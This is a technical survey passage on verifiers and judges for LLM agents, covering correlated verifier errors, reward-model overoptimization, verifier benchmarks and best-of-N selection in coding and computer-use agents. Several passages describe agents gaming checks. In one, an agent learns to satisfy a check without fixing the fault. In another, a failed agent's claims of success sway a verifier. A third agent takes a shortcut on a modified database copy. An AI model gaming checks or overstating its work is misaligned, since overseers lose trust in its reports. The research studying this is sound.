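A verifier built from the same model as the generator may miss the errors that the generator tends to make. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites a test of 14 open models in which the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

If the verifier can never catch a share b of the generator's errors, repeating the check has a ceiling:

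ceiling = p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

This assumes that repeated checks eventually catch all the other errors and never reject a correct answer. With b = 0.1, the ceiling is 81% at p = 0.3 and 34% at p = 0.05.

Partial overlap also reduces the value of extra checks. Han calculates a case in which half the answers are right, each check catches 70% of the errors on average, and no check rejects a right answer. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the surviving answers would be right. If checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure drops to 95.3%. The first check removes the obvious errors, so the errors left for later checks are mostly ones the verifier is likely to miss again. If the checks also reject correct answers, adding more checks can eventually make the surviving answers worse.

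Majority voting among checks has a similar limit. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that the error of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of independent checks, but only for answers the verifier already tends to judge correctly. Sampling new answers doesn't correct the verifier either, since it only extends the search.

Han recommends a verifier from a different model family or one that uses different evidence, such as tool output. Changing the family may not be enough, because Han cites a panel of nine judges from seven families that provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

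### Overoptimising a learned score

With the verifiers in the table, more attempts never hurt on a single task. With a learned score, they can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model standing in for human judgment. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, selected answers by the smaller models' scores, and tracked the gold score of the selected answers. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed

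gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the submitted answers from the generator's usual ones. α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is 0.83 with 10 attempts, 1.00 with about 150, and 0.75 with about 22,000. Most of the benefit of best-of-N therefore comes from the early attempts, and it declines slowly as attempts are added past the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

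Random noise explains part of the shortfall. The highest-scoring answer among many attempts is usually a good one whose score was also raised by noise. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, quality rises on average by only half as much as the score. But it does still rise, so this kind of noise cannot explain an actual decline in quality.

For answers that are either right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy can fall as more are sampled only if the verifier's ROC curve bends upwards somewhere. In that case, answers in some range of high scores are right less often than answers in a range below it. A verifier that scores long, confident solutions too highly could have such a curve. The fall in accuracy that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond about 400 solutions suggests that their verifier had one on some problems.

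More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used for training and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, selecting harder adds nothing. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by a factor of only about 1.4. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller learned ones. Both this work and Gao and colleagues' treat another model's score as the truth and select among single responses, so neither measures how quickly an agent's work would deteriorate.

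Step-by-step search gives a verifier many more chances to err. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* observes that seemingly harmless errors in a learned step verifier can grow into complete failure during generation. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when scores are noisy, always keeping the highest-scoring step favours overrated steps, so a wider search can give worse results.

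### Which assumptions fail for agents

The acceptance formula and the best-of-N results assume independent attempts from the same starting point and a verifier with fixed error rates. Separate runs of a coding agent, each in a fresh copy of the project, come close to meeting these assumptions. Other agents work in environments that are harder to reset. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that take full or partial effect while the agent receives an unreliable report of the result. An agent that retries an order after a timeout may buy the item twice. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that restoring a saved state is slow and that replaying the actions can introduce errors.

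Independence also fails when an agent revises its work after each rejection. *Bounded Loops* (2026) considers an agent that submits faulty work to the same check up to m times. If the check wrongly accepts the work with probability a each time, the chance that it is eventually accepted is 1 − (1 − a)^m. At a = 0.05 and m = 10, this is 40%. If the agent learns what satisfies the check without fixing the fault, a rises with each attempt and the chance is higher.

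*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) offers a stopping rule that limits the chance of accepting a wrong proposal over repeated rounds. The rule compares the verifier's latest scores with those of known wrong proposals from the same round of past runs. It then computes an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 for wrong proposals and therefore reaches 100 for at most 1% of them. A system with ten rounds could accept a proposal only if its e-value is at least 100, which would keep the chance that its first acceptance is wrong to at most 10%.

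The e-value cannot exceed the number of wrong proposals on record for that round plus one, so reaching this threshold requires at least 99 wrong proposals per round. Hegazy and colleagues use the past runs to relax the threshold where they can, and tested the method on protein design. The guarantee holds no matter how the generator reacts to the verifier during a run, but the new run must come from the same distribution as the old ones. A developer who switches models would therefore need to collect and label new runs.

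## Tests on outputs with known errors

The formulas in the theory section take a verifier's error rates as given. To measure those rates, researchers collect finished outputs, have people or programs mark the errors, and test whether the verifier finds them. This avoids running the agent again and tests every verifier on the same cases. Most of the verifiers tested this way are prompted general models, and only some of the tests include a trained verifier for comparison.

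### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024), the source of the error-finding scores for Qwen's verifiers and StepWiser, contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems ranging from school to olympiad level. People marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. The verifier has to name that step or say that the solution has no errors. Its score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

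E is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and C is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. Rejecting a flawed solution but naming the wrong step does not count toward E. A verifier that finds the error in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones scores 72, and one that accepts everything scores 0.

A step verifier that outputs numbers also needs a cutoff. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and accepts the solution if no step does.

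Human annotators also found wrong steps in solutions that reached the right final answer. Among these solutions, 3.5% had an error in the school problems, 18.8% in the MATH problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% in the two olympiad-level sets.

When ProcessBench appeared, trained step verifiers often did worse on it than prompted models, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Qwen's verifiers raised the scores for trained models in early 2025, but progress has been slow since then. In a September 2026 comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* beat Qwen's early verifier on the MATH problems but not overall. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *SPRM* (2026) reports both accuracies alongside the F1 score. However, prompted o1-mini had already reached 87.9 in 2024, so ProcessBench probably can't distinguish well between today's strongest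 models.

### Choosing between two actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers for agents on 984 cases built from four sets of tool-using tasks. In each case, the verifier sees the history of a run, a right next action and a plausible wrong one. It has to pick the right one, so guessing scores 50%.

In one case, a user wants some files copied into a backup folder, and the copy command works only on files in the current directory. The right action changes directory first. The wrong action gives the command a full file path, which breaks the tool's rules even though it shows that the agent understood the request.

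Li and colleagues collected wrong actions in two ways. For some cases, they gave a model the beginning of a reference solution and kept the model's next action if it differed from the reference. For others, they let an agent run freely. A language model located the first mistake in each failed run and proposed a correction. Three models voted on whether the action labelled right was better than the one labelled wrong. People agreed with the outcome on 96 of 100 randomly drawn cases.

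They also trained a verifier from Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, using cases from two of the four sets:

| Source of the cases | Qwen3-4B, prompted | Qwen3-4B, trained | GPT-5, prompted | Claude 4.5 Haiku, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 63.5% | 84.7% | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| ToolTalk | 66.2% | 73.3% | 82.5% | 93.0% |
| ToolSandbox (used in training) | 37.8% | 70.0% | 83.7% | 70.0% |
| BFCL (used in training) | 30.1% | 86.4% | 44.1% | 45.9% |
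| Average | 49.4% | 78.6% | 74.4% | 75.1% |

The trained verifier has the highest average, but only because of BFCL. On the other three sets it averages 76.0%, compared with 84.5% for GPT-5 and 84.8% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Training improved the small model on tasks it had never seen, by 21 points on GTA and 7 on ToolTalk. Two versions trained by imitation got worse on unfamiliar tasks. Existing step verifiers for mathematics and web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

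On BFCL, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku preferred the action labelled wrong more often than not, although both had helped to check the labels. This may be because the benchmark's tools have peculiar rules, like those of the copy command, that a verifier can learn from examples but a general model overlooks. Some of the labels may also be wrong.

### Labelling every step of a run

For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people labeled all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five agents, ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. Each agent attempted 200 tasks, including web research, function calls and customer service.

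A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference. For example, opening a valid web address that returns an error page gets 0. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

Two people labelled each run separately. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have swayed them. Fan and colleagues therefore asked another group to relabel 100 runs without the suggestions, and this group agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

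Fan and colleagues then prompted 20 general models to label the same runs. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, extended reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, extended reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the labels almost as often as the second group of people did. The other scores are less impressive because roughly 60% of steps are labelled +1, so a judge that approved every step would beat Qwen3-4B and come within about 10 points of GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning. The second column also counts a run as correct when both the judge and the people found no errors.

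Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B mostly erred by rating steps too highly. Both tended to label wrong steps as correct, and Qwen did so more often. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the models usually mistook them for correct ones. Whether a search was useful often becomes clear only when the agent later uses or ignores the result.

A high share of correct steps doesn't necessarily mean an agent is good. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks, but a relatively high share of its steps were correct, because on hard tasks it often gave up before its errors could accumulate.

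None of the 20 judges was a trained verifier. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on the labels of 800 runs. Its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. That is higher than GPT-5.2's score with medium reasoning, though GPT-5.2 was tested on the full set. The 200 runs may also include tasks from the training data, since the benchmark has five runs of every task.

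### Judging work done on a screen

An agent that operates a computer through its screen leaves a record of clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, tests judges on these records. They cover 10 kinds of software and come from seven agents with success rates from 25.9% to 50.8%. For the test of individual steps, people marked key actions as good or bad. The team found that general models judged the runs better than models specialised in operating computers.

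*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two standard prompts, one from the OpenCUA project and one written for SE-WSM, a trained verifier with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own system uses the general model Qwen3.6-27B without further training. It divides a run into groups of actions that share a subgoal, judges each action within its group, and then judges the group's contribution to the task.

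| Judge | Good actions accepted | Bad actions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenCUA prompt | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5, SE-WSM prompt | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, OpenCUA prompt | 95.1% | 36.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SE-WSM prompt | 69.8% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B in the grouping system | 88.5% | 73.2% | 81.2% |
| SE-WSM-7B, trained | 48.4% | 62.2% | 54.9% |

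The trained verifier barely beats guessing. Changing the prompt makes GPT-5 strict instead of lenient but hardly changes its overall accuracy, so a model's "bias towards acceptance" may partly come from the prompt. How the system presents the evidence matters as much as the model, since a 27-billion-parameter model with grouping outperforms GPT-5. The percentages imply about 346 labelled actions, so the smaller model's 3.5-point lead over GPT-5's better result is about 12 actions.

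*SeekJudge* (2026) introduces a harder test, CUAStepBench, which covers 278 tasks in 177 applications. People labelled every step as correct or incorrect. By design, the benchmark retains cases on which SeekJudge's own teacher models had low confidence.

The F1 score here combines precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong steps that the judge flags. The trained verifier SeekJudge-9B scores 38.1. In the same framework, Qwen3.5-9B, a model of similar size without verifier training, scores 31.4, and the larger Qwen3.6-27B scores 36.3. Training brought a small model slightly ahead of one three times its size. But SeekJudge also ran its framework on stronger general models, including Gemini, and they reached 45.7 even though the benchmark is weighted towards difficult cases.

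Shang and colleagues' system scores 40.1 on CUAStepBench. It finds 57.0% of the wrong steps, compared with 33.3% for SeekJudge-9B, but more than two thirds of its flags are false alarms.

### Grading the critiques themselves

A critic's feedback can mislead an agent even when the critic flags the right step. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked people to grade the written critiques. Two prompted models wrote these critiques when judging 225 runs by customer service and coding agents. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the runs at both high and low reasoning effort.

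For each flagged step, the judge had seen only the run up to that point, as it would when monitoring a live agent. The three human graders saw the whole run and chose one of three grades. All three graded an initial batch of 15 runs, and their agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Judge | Critiques | Right step and reason | Right step, poor reason | False alarm |
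|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Overall, just under half of the critiques (555 of 1,131) were fully correct. More reasoning cut GPT-OSS-120B's false alarms from 187 to 68 and raised its fully correct critiques from 157 to 250. Even the better judges gave a poor reason for about a quarter of their flags. Kong and colleagues found a similar gap on mathematical proofs.

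Qwen3-235B has the lowest false alarm rate, but it flagged only 216 real errors, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. The graders did not look for errors that every judge had missed, so Counsel cannot be used to calculate what share of all errors the judges found. Counsel also includes no trained verifiers. Pisupati and colleagues intend the grades to be used to train better critics and models that filter out bad critiques.

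### Errors in papers and the quality of ideas

Prompted judges have improved very quickly at detecting some kinds of error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers, each on the effects of a policy such as a tax or a law, and reviewing them all by hand would have cost too much. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) introduces CRED, a classification of possible errors in such papers, and a benchmark that measures how many known errors a verifier reports.

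The first reasoning models, from about eighteen months before the study, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

The 99% recall comes from papers with one known error each. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as a carelessly written one probably would. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, since a verifier could report every known error by objecting to everything. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, but with an older model, Codex 5.5. They also found the verifiers' confidence scores too poorly calibrated to use for deciding which papers a person should still check.

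Models have done far worse at judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of 92 pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general agent tests.

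With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. But progress as rapid as that on CRED would still have shown up.

The tasks differ in what makes an answer correct. A paper's description of its data or method is either true or false, and a verifier can often find the evidence by reading closely. The value of a research proposal depends on the results of experiments that nobody has run, and the only available labels are opinions. At first, the researchers in TASTE agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and filtering for strong confidence raised this to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

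When two proposals responded to the same research prompt, the models also seemed to put too much weight on how well each one answered it. On 74 pairs from different prompts, Fable 5 scored 69%. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. One reader of the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

An agent's verifier has to check facts, such as whether a coding agent's report matches its test log, and mistakes of this kind are like the errors in CRED. It also has to judge whether an action, such as reading one more file, is worth the time. That judgment is closer to choosing a research proposal, and the neutral steps in AgentProcessBench show how difficult it is.

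### Better generators make errors harder to find

The rising false positive rate that Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The study used 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) as both generators and verifiers. The tasks were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning about a text or a scientific problem, all with known answers.

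The verifiers were prompted, not trained for the task. Each one read a problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a verdict without seeing the right answer. When measuring how often the verifiers rejected wrong answers, Zhou and colleagues kept the comparison fair by using only problems where every generator had produced at least one wrong answer.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. These two generators are near opposite ends of the range, but nearly all the verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger generators on all three kinds of task. Stronger generators made fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. Instead, they might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer.

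Problem difficulty mostly affected whether verifiers accepted right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that false rejections rose from 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of the problems to 49.0% on the hardest. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results. On hard problems, 39.1% of their false rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

A more capable verifier did not solve this. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o helped little more than Qwen2.5-7B, and filtering answers with either verifier raised the share that were correct by at most about 10 points. GPT-4o was more useful with weaker generators. On fairly easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Zhou and colleagues found the same decline in error detection with reasoning models and with the much larger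 Qwen3-235B.

A verifier's benchmark score depends on which models wrote the outputs. A verifier that finds most of the errors made by a 2024 model may miss most of those made by that model's successor. As Gupta and Joshi point out, almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs.

### From the test set to a real run

Wrong labels limit what these tests can measure. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human-labeled steps used to train several verifiers, are wrong. Grading programs also mislabel outputs. In one of Counsel's coding tasks, an agent calculated the right average prices and rounded them to two decimals. The program marked the answer wrong because its answer key had more digits, although the task never mentioned rounding. Pisupati and colleagues screened the tasks to reduce such cases.

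Test sets also contain a far higher proportion of errors than a good agent's work does. On CUARewardBench, where nearly half of the labelled actions are bad, 85% of the rejections by Shang and colleagues' system are right. If an agent made 5 bad actions in every 100 and the system's error rates stayed the same, the system would reject about 4 of the bad actions and 11 of the good ones, so only about a quarter of its rejections would be right.

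Two of the benchmark papers test whether judges with better scores also make better choices. Li and colleagues used various judges to guide best-of-8 selection on GTA and BFCL. Judges with higher ToolPRMBench scores produced larger gains, while those scoring below 50% often gave worse results than using no judge.

In AgentProcessBench, judging steps more accurately did not always lead to better choices between attempts. On the research tasks in GAIA, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 73.8% of steps correctly, while DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning labelled 60.2% correctly. Each judge also chose among eight attempts, using its verdict on the outcome and then its step labels. DeepSeek's choices succeeded 64.2% of the time and Gemini's 58.5%. The percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, so the difference is about three tasks.

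Unlike selecting among attempts, warning an agent in the middle of a run changes what it does next, and recorded runs cannot show whether that change helps. In one experiment, a critic accurately predicted failures on recorded runs but made agents less successful when it intervened.

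## Experiments that choose among finished attempts

Choosing among finished attempts can't harmfully interrupt a run, because the agent never receives the verifier's verdict. The verifier can do damage only by picking a failed attempt when a successful one was available. A verifier that scores at random wastes money but doesn't lower the success rate below that of a single attempt. The rate would fall below that only if the scores favoured failed attempts.

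These experiments make it easy to compare verifiers fairly, since researchers can store the attempts once and have every verifier choose from the same set. But the results apply only to complete runs by the agents that produced those attempts.

### A verifier trained on an agent's own runs

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 real Python issues with working test environments, none of them from the projects in SWE-bench. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as an agent on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. They then trained another copy of the model as a verifier, which reads a whole run with its final patch and answers YES or NO.

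The verifier was trained on 1,318 successful runs and the same number of failed ones. GPT-4o and Claude produced 443 of the successful runs, and the fine-tuned agent produced the other 875. The tests in each environment labeled runs as successes or failures, so nobody had to read them.

The verifier's choices solved 29.8% of the issues with eight attempts per task and 32.0% with 16. A perfect verifier would have solved 37.8% and 42.8%, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible improvement in both cases.

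In a separate comparison, a verifier trained on both sources reached about 27% with eight attempts, while one trained only on runs by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%, hardly better than a single attempt. The verifier apparently needs examples of its own agent's failures. Pan and colleagues also found that training a small set of added weights worked better than updating the whole model (29.8% against 27.2%), perhaps because it reduced overfitting.

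On SWE-bench Lite, with a different agent framework, results stopped improving after four attempts with a 7-billion-parameter verifier but were still improving at eight with a 32-billion-parameter one.

### Adding generated tests

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combined a learned verifier with tests that a model writes for each issue. The agent, also a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. A 14-billion-parameter verifier learned from successful and failed runs to answer YES or NO. A 32-billion-parameter testing agent explored the project and wrote scripts of ten tests each, covering the bug and related corner cases.

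The selector works in three stages:

1. It keeps only the attempts that the learned verifier ranks highest.
2. It runs the project's existing tests and drops any patch that passes fewer of them than the best patch does.
3. It scores each remaining patch by the number of generated tests it passes plus the learned verifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose two patches for the SymPy bug both pass nine of the ten generated tests, and the learned verifier scores them 0.8 and 0.3. Their totals are 9.8 and 9.3, so the learned score breaks the tie. A third patch that passes all ten would beat both, even with a learned score of 0.1, provided it got through the first stage.

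The table compares this selector with its parts and with SWE-Gym's verifier. All figures are for SWE-bench Verified, and the agents date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Selector | Attempts | pass@1 | Selected | Oracle pass@N | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: learned verifier | 8 | 20.6% | 29.8% | 37.8% | 53% |
| Pan and colleagues: learned verifier | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
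| Jain and colleagues: tests alone | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% | 31% |
| Jain and colleagues: learned verifier alone | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% | 28% |
| Jain and colleagues: both | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |

The tests and the learned verifier each levelled off at about 43% as more attempts were added, the kind of ceiling that the ROC curve predicts. Combining them produced almost twice the gain of either alone, because they fail in different ways.

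The generated tests often failed to separate good patches from bad ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and wrong patches. Many tests never reproduced the bug, and many others crashed or failed even on the correct solution. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. The selector's first stage limits the effect of such tests, and removing it lowered the score from 51.0% to 49.8%.

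The learned verifier rarely produces ties, but unlike the tests, it can accept a failed run because of how the agent describes its own work. In one failed SymPy run that the verifier had accepted, Jain and colleagues found that the two passages receiving the most attention inside the model were the agent's announcement that the fix worked and its closing list of achievements, which included handling edge cases. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines a verdict. A verifier trained on patches alone did worse, at 37.6% instead of 42.8%, so the record of the run is useful even though some of it is misleading.

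Writing more tests can also be a better use of money than making more attempts. With 16 attempts, the combined selector scored 47.6%. Adding five more attempts raised the score to 48.4%, while running the testing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%. A run of the testing agent also usually costs much less than an attempt at the issue.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a selector that uses a trained model, SWE-World, to simulate three test runs of each patch and give a reason for its verdict. The selector executes no code, so it doesn't need a working test environment, but its verdict is still a model's prediction.

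### A rival that needs no training

*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, published in July 2026, improves selection with a general model by changing how it collects the model's scores. The coding experiments use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The prompt contains two attempts at the same task and an instruction to rate each from 1 to 20.

An ordinary prompted judge returns the single most likely rating. This method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to all 20 ratings and calculates the expected value:

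expected rating = P(1) × 1 + P(2) × 2 + … + P(20) × 20

Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of an 18 and a 40% chance of a 14, and another a 60% chance of an 18 and a 40% chance of a 20. The most likely rating is 18 for both, so an ordinary judge reports a tie. The expected ratings are 16.4 and 18.8. (The learned verifiers in SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym do something similar with a two-word scale, since they use the probability of YES as the score.)

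The method repeats each rating eight times for each of three criteria: whether the run meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. It then averages all 24 ratings.

On pairs of attempts at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, each of these changes raised the accuracy of the choice by a few points. Using 20 rating tokens instead of one raised it from 73.1% to 77.5%, and repeating the rating 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one alone. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score on 26.7% of pairs when it rated them once.

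One pair came from a task to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other agent interrupted the original query twice, ran it on a modified copy of the database instead, and submitted a query that failed the hidden test. Over 100 repeated judgments on a scale of 1 to 5, the ordinary judge preferred the successful run 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would make it right about 56 times. Using expected values, the judge preferred the successful run 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on the 20-point scale. It preferred the failed run the other 31 and 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

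### A tournament with fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair of attempts becomes expensive, since 20 attempts make 190 pairs. The method therefore compares most attempts only with a few strong ones, called pivots:

1. It arranges the N attempts in a random ring and compares each with its neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels any preference for a position.
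2. It takes the k attempts with the best results as pivots.
3. It compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. It submits the attempt with the highest average preference over all its comparisons.

A comparison yields a degree of preference, not a simple win. The method rescales the two ratings to between 0 and 1 and computes

preference for A = 1 / (1 + e^−(rating of A − rating of B))

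Expected ratings of 18.8 and 16.4 rescale to 0.94 and 0.81, which gives a 53% preference for the first, so a narrow lead counts only slightly more than a tie.

For N attempts and k pivots, the tournament needs at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 74 for 20 attempts and three pivots. In a test on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with 20 attempts each, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Choosing an attempt by comparing every pair raised the success rate to 67.4% and took 13,111 comparisons. With one pivot, the tournament kept most of that gain, reaching 65.8% with 2,570 comparisons, about a fifth as many. With nine pivots, it reached 67.1% with 9,630 comparisons.

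The main results cover four benchmarks. In one of them, RoboRewardBench, the judge watches two videos of a robot following the same instruction and decides in which one the robot made more progress, instead of choosing among attempts at a task.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Single attempt | Selected | Oracle pass@N | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 5 attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
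| SWE-bench Verified | 1 attempt each by 3 models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 5 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 73.3% | not given | – |
| RoboRewardBench | pairs of videos | – | 87.4% of pairs | – | – |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is about three of its 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, 76.1% is the average of three models, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone. Using only Opus would have scored 1.4 points below the verifier's result, a difference of seven tasks out of 500, with about a third as many attempts.

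### What training still adds

The SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym experiments recovered higher shares than these, but this doesn't show that their trained verifiers are better. Those verifiers judged much weaker agents, whose errors are easier to spot, and had more attempts to choose from.

RoboRewardBench offers a more direct comparison. An untrained judge, Qwen 3.6 35B, scored 87.4% with eight ratings per video. That beat RoboReward-8B, trained on about 45,000 robot episodes (81.4%), and Robometer-4B, trained on about a million comparisons (78.8%). With one rating per video, the untrained judge scored 81.5%, so its lead over RoboReward-8B came from the repeated ratings. It was also a much larger model. When *LLM-as-a-Verifier* applied expected values and repeated ratings to RoboReward-8B itself, the model's average error against human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. Developers can therefore combine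 the scoring method with training.

An ordinary prompted judge is already a strong baseline on code. On SWE-bench Lite, where single attempts solved 23.5% of issues, simple ratings by a prompted judge raised the score to 29.7%, and the full method raised it to 33.0%. A trained verifier for coding agents has to beat that baseline or match it with less compute. SWE-Gym's main experiments don't test this, because they compare versions of the trained verifier only with one another.

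### Choosing single actions

Training made a clearer difference when small models chose an agent's next action. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with agents that do household tasks in simulated homes. Its system, VEGAS, samples 16 candidate actions at each step, such as picking up an apple or going to the table. A generative verifier writes five checks of each candidate, each ending in yes or no, and the agent carries out the action with the most yes verdicts.

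Choosing during a run is riskier than choosing among finished runs, because a bad choice leads the agent into a situation it might otherwise have avoided, and every later step starts from there.

The existing training data contained only successful runs, so Singhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 rewrite them with realistic mistakes. These included trying to pick up a tennis racket before finding it, fetching an apple instead of a banana, and switching on a microwave without first opening it. o3 also explained why each action was right or wrong, and the verifier was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong examples.

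| Agent and benchmark | No verifier | Prompted verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B on LangR | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B on EB-ALFRED | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B on EB-ALFRED | 48% | 48% | 51% |

In each row, the agent and both verifiers started from the same model. Prompting that model to check its candidates gave no improvement, so sampling more actions was not enough. Success rates rose most on some of the hardest tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rose from 25% to 34% on LangR instructions that involve more objects than any in the training data, and from 22% to 34% on EB-ALFRED's long tasks.

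The small trained verifier also helped agents it had never trained with. It raised the EB-ALFRED score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model more than 20 times its size, from 30% to 38%, and that of InternVL-3.5-38B from 24% to 35%.

These results show that a model with 3 or 4 billion parameters needs training to do this job. The prompted verifiers were just as small, so the results don't show that a strong general model would also need training. The obvious model to compare against is o3, which wrote all the training data. Distilling its judgments into a small model makes the checks cheaper, and a verifier trained with a much cheaper teacher, Qwen3-VL-8B, still reached 69% on LangR.

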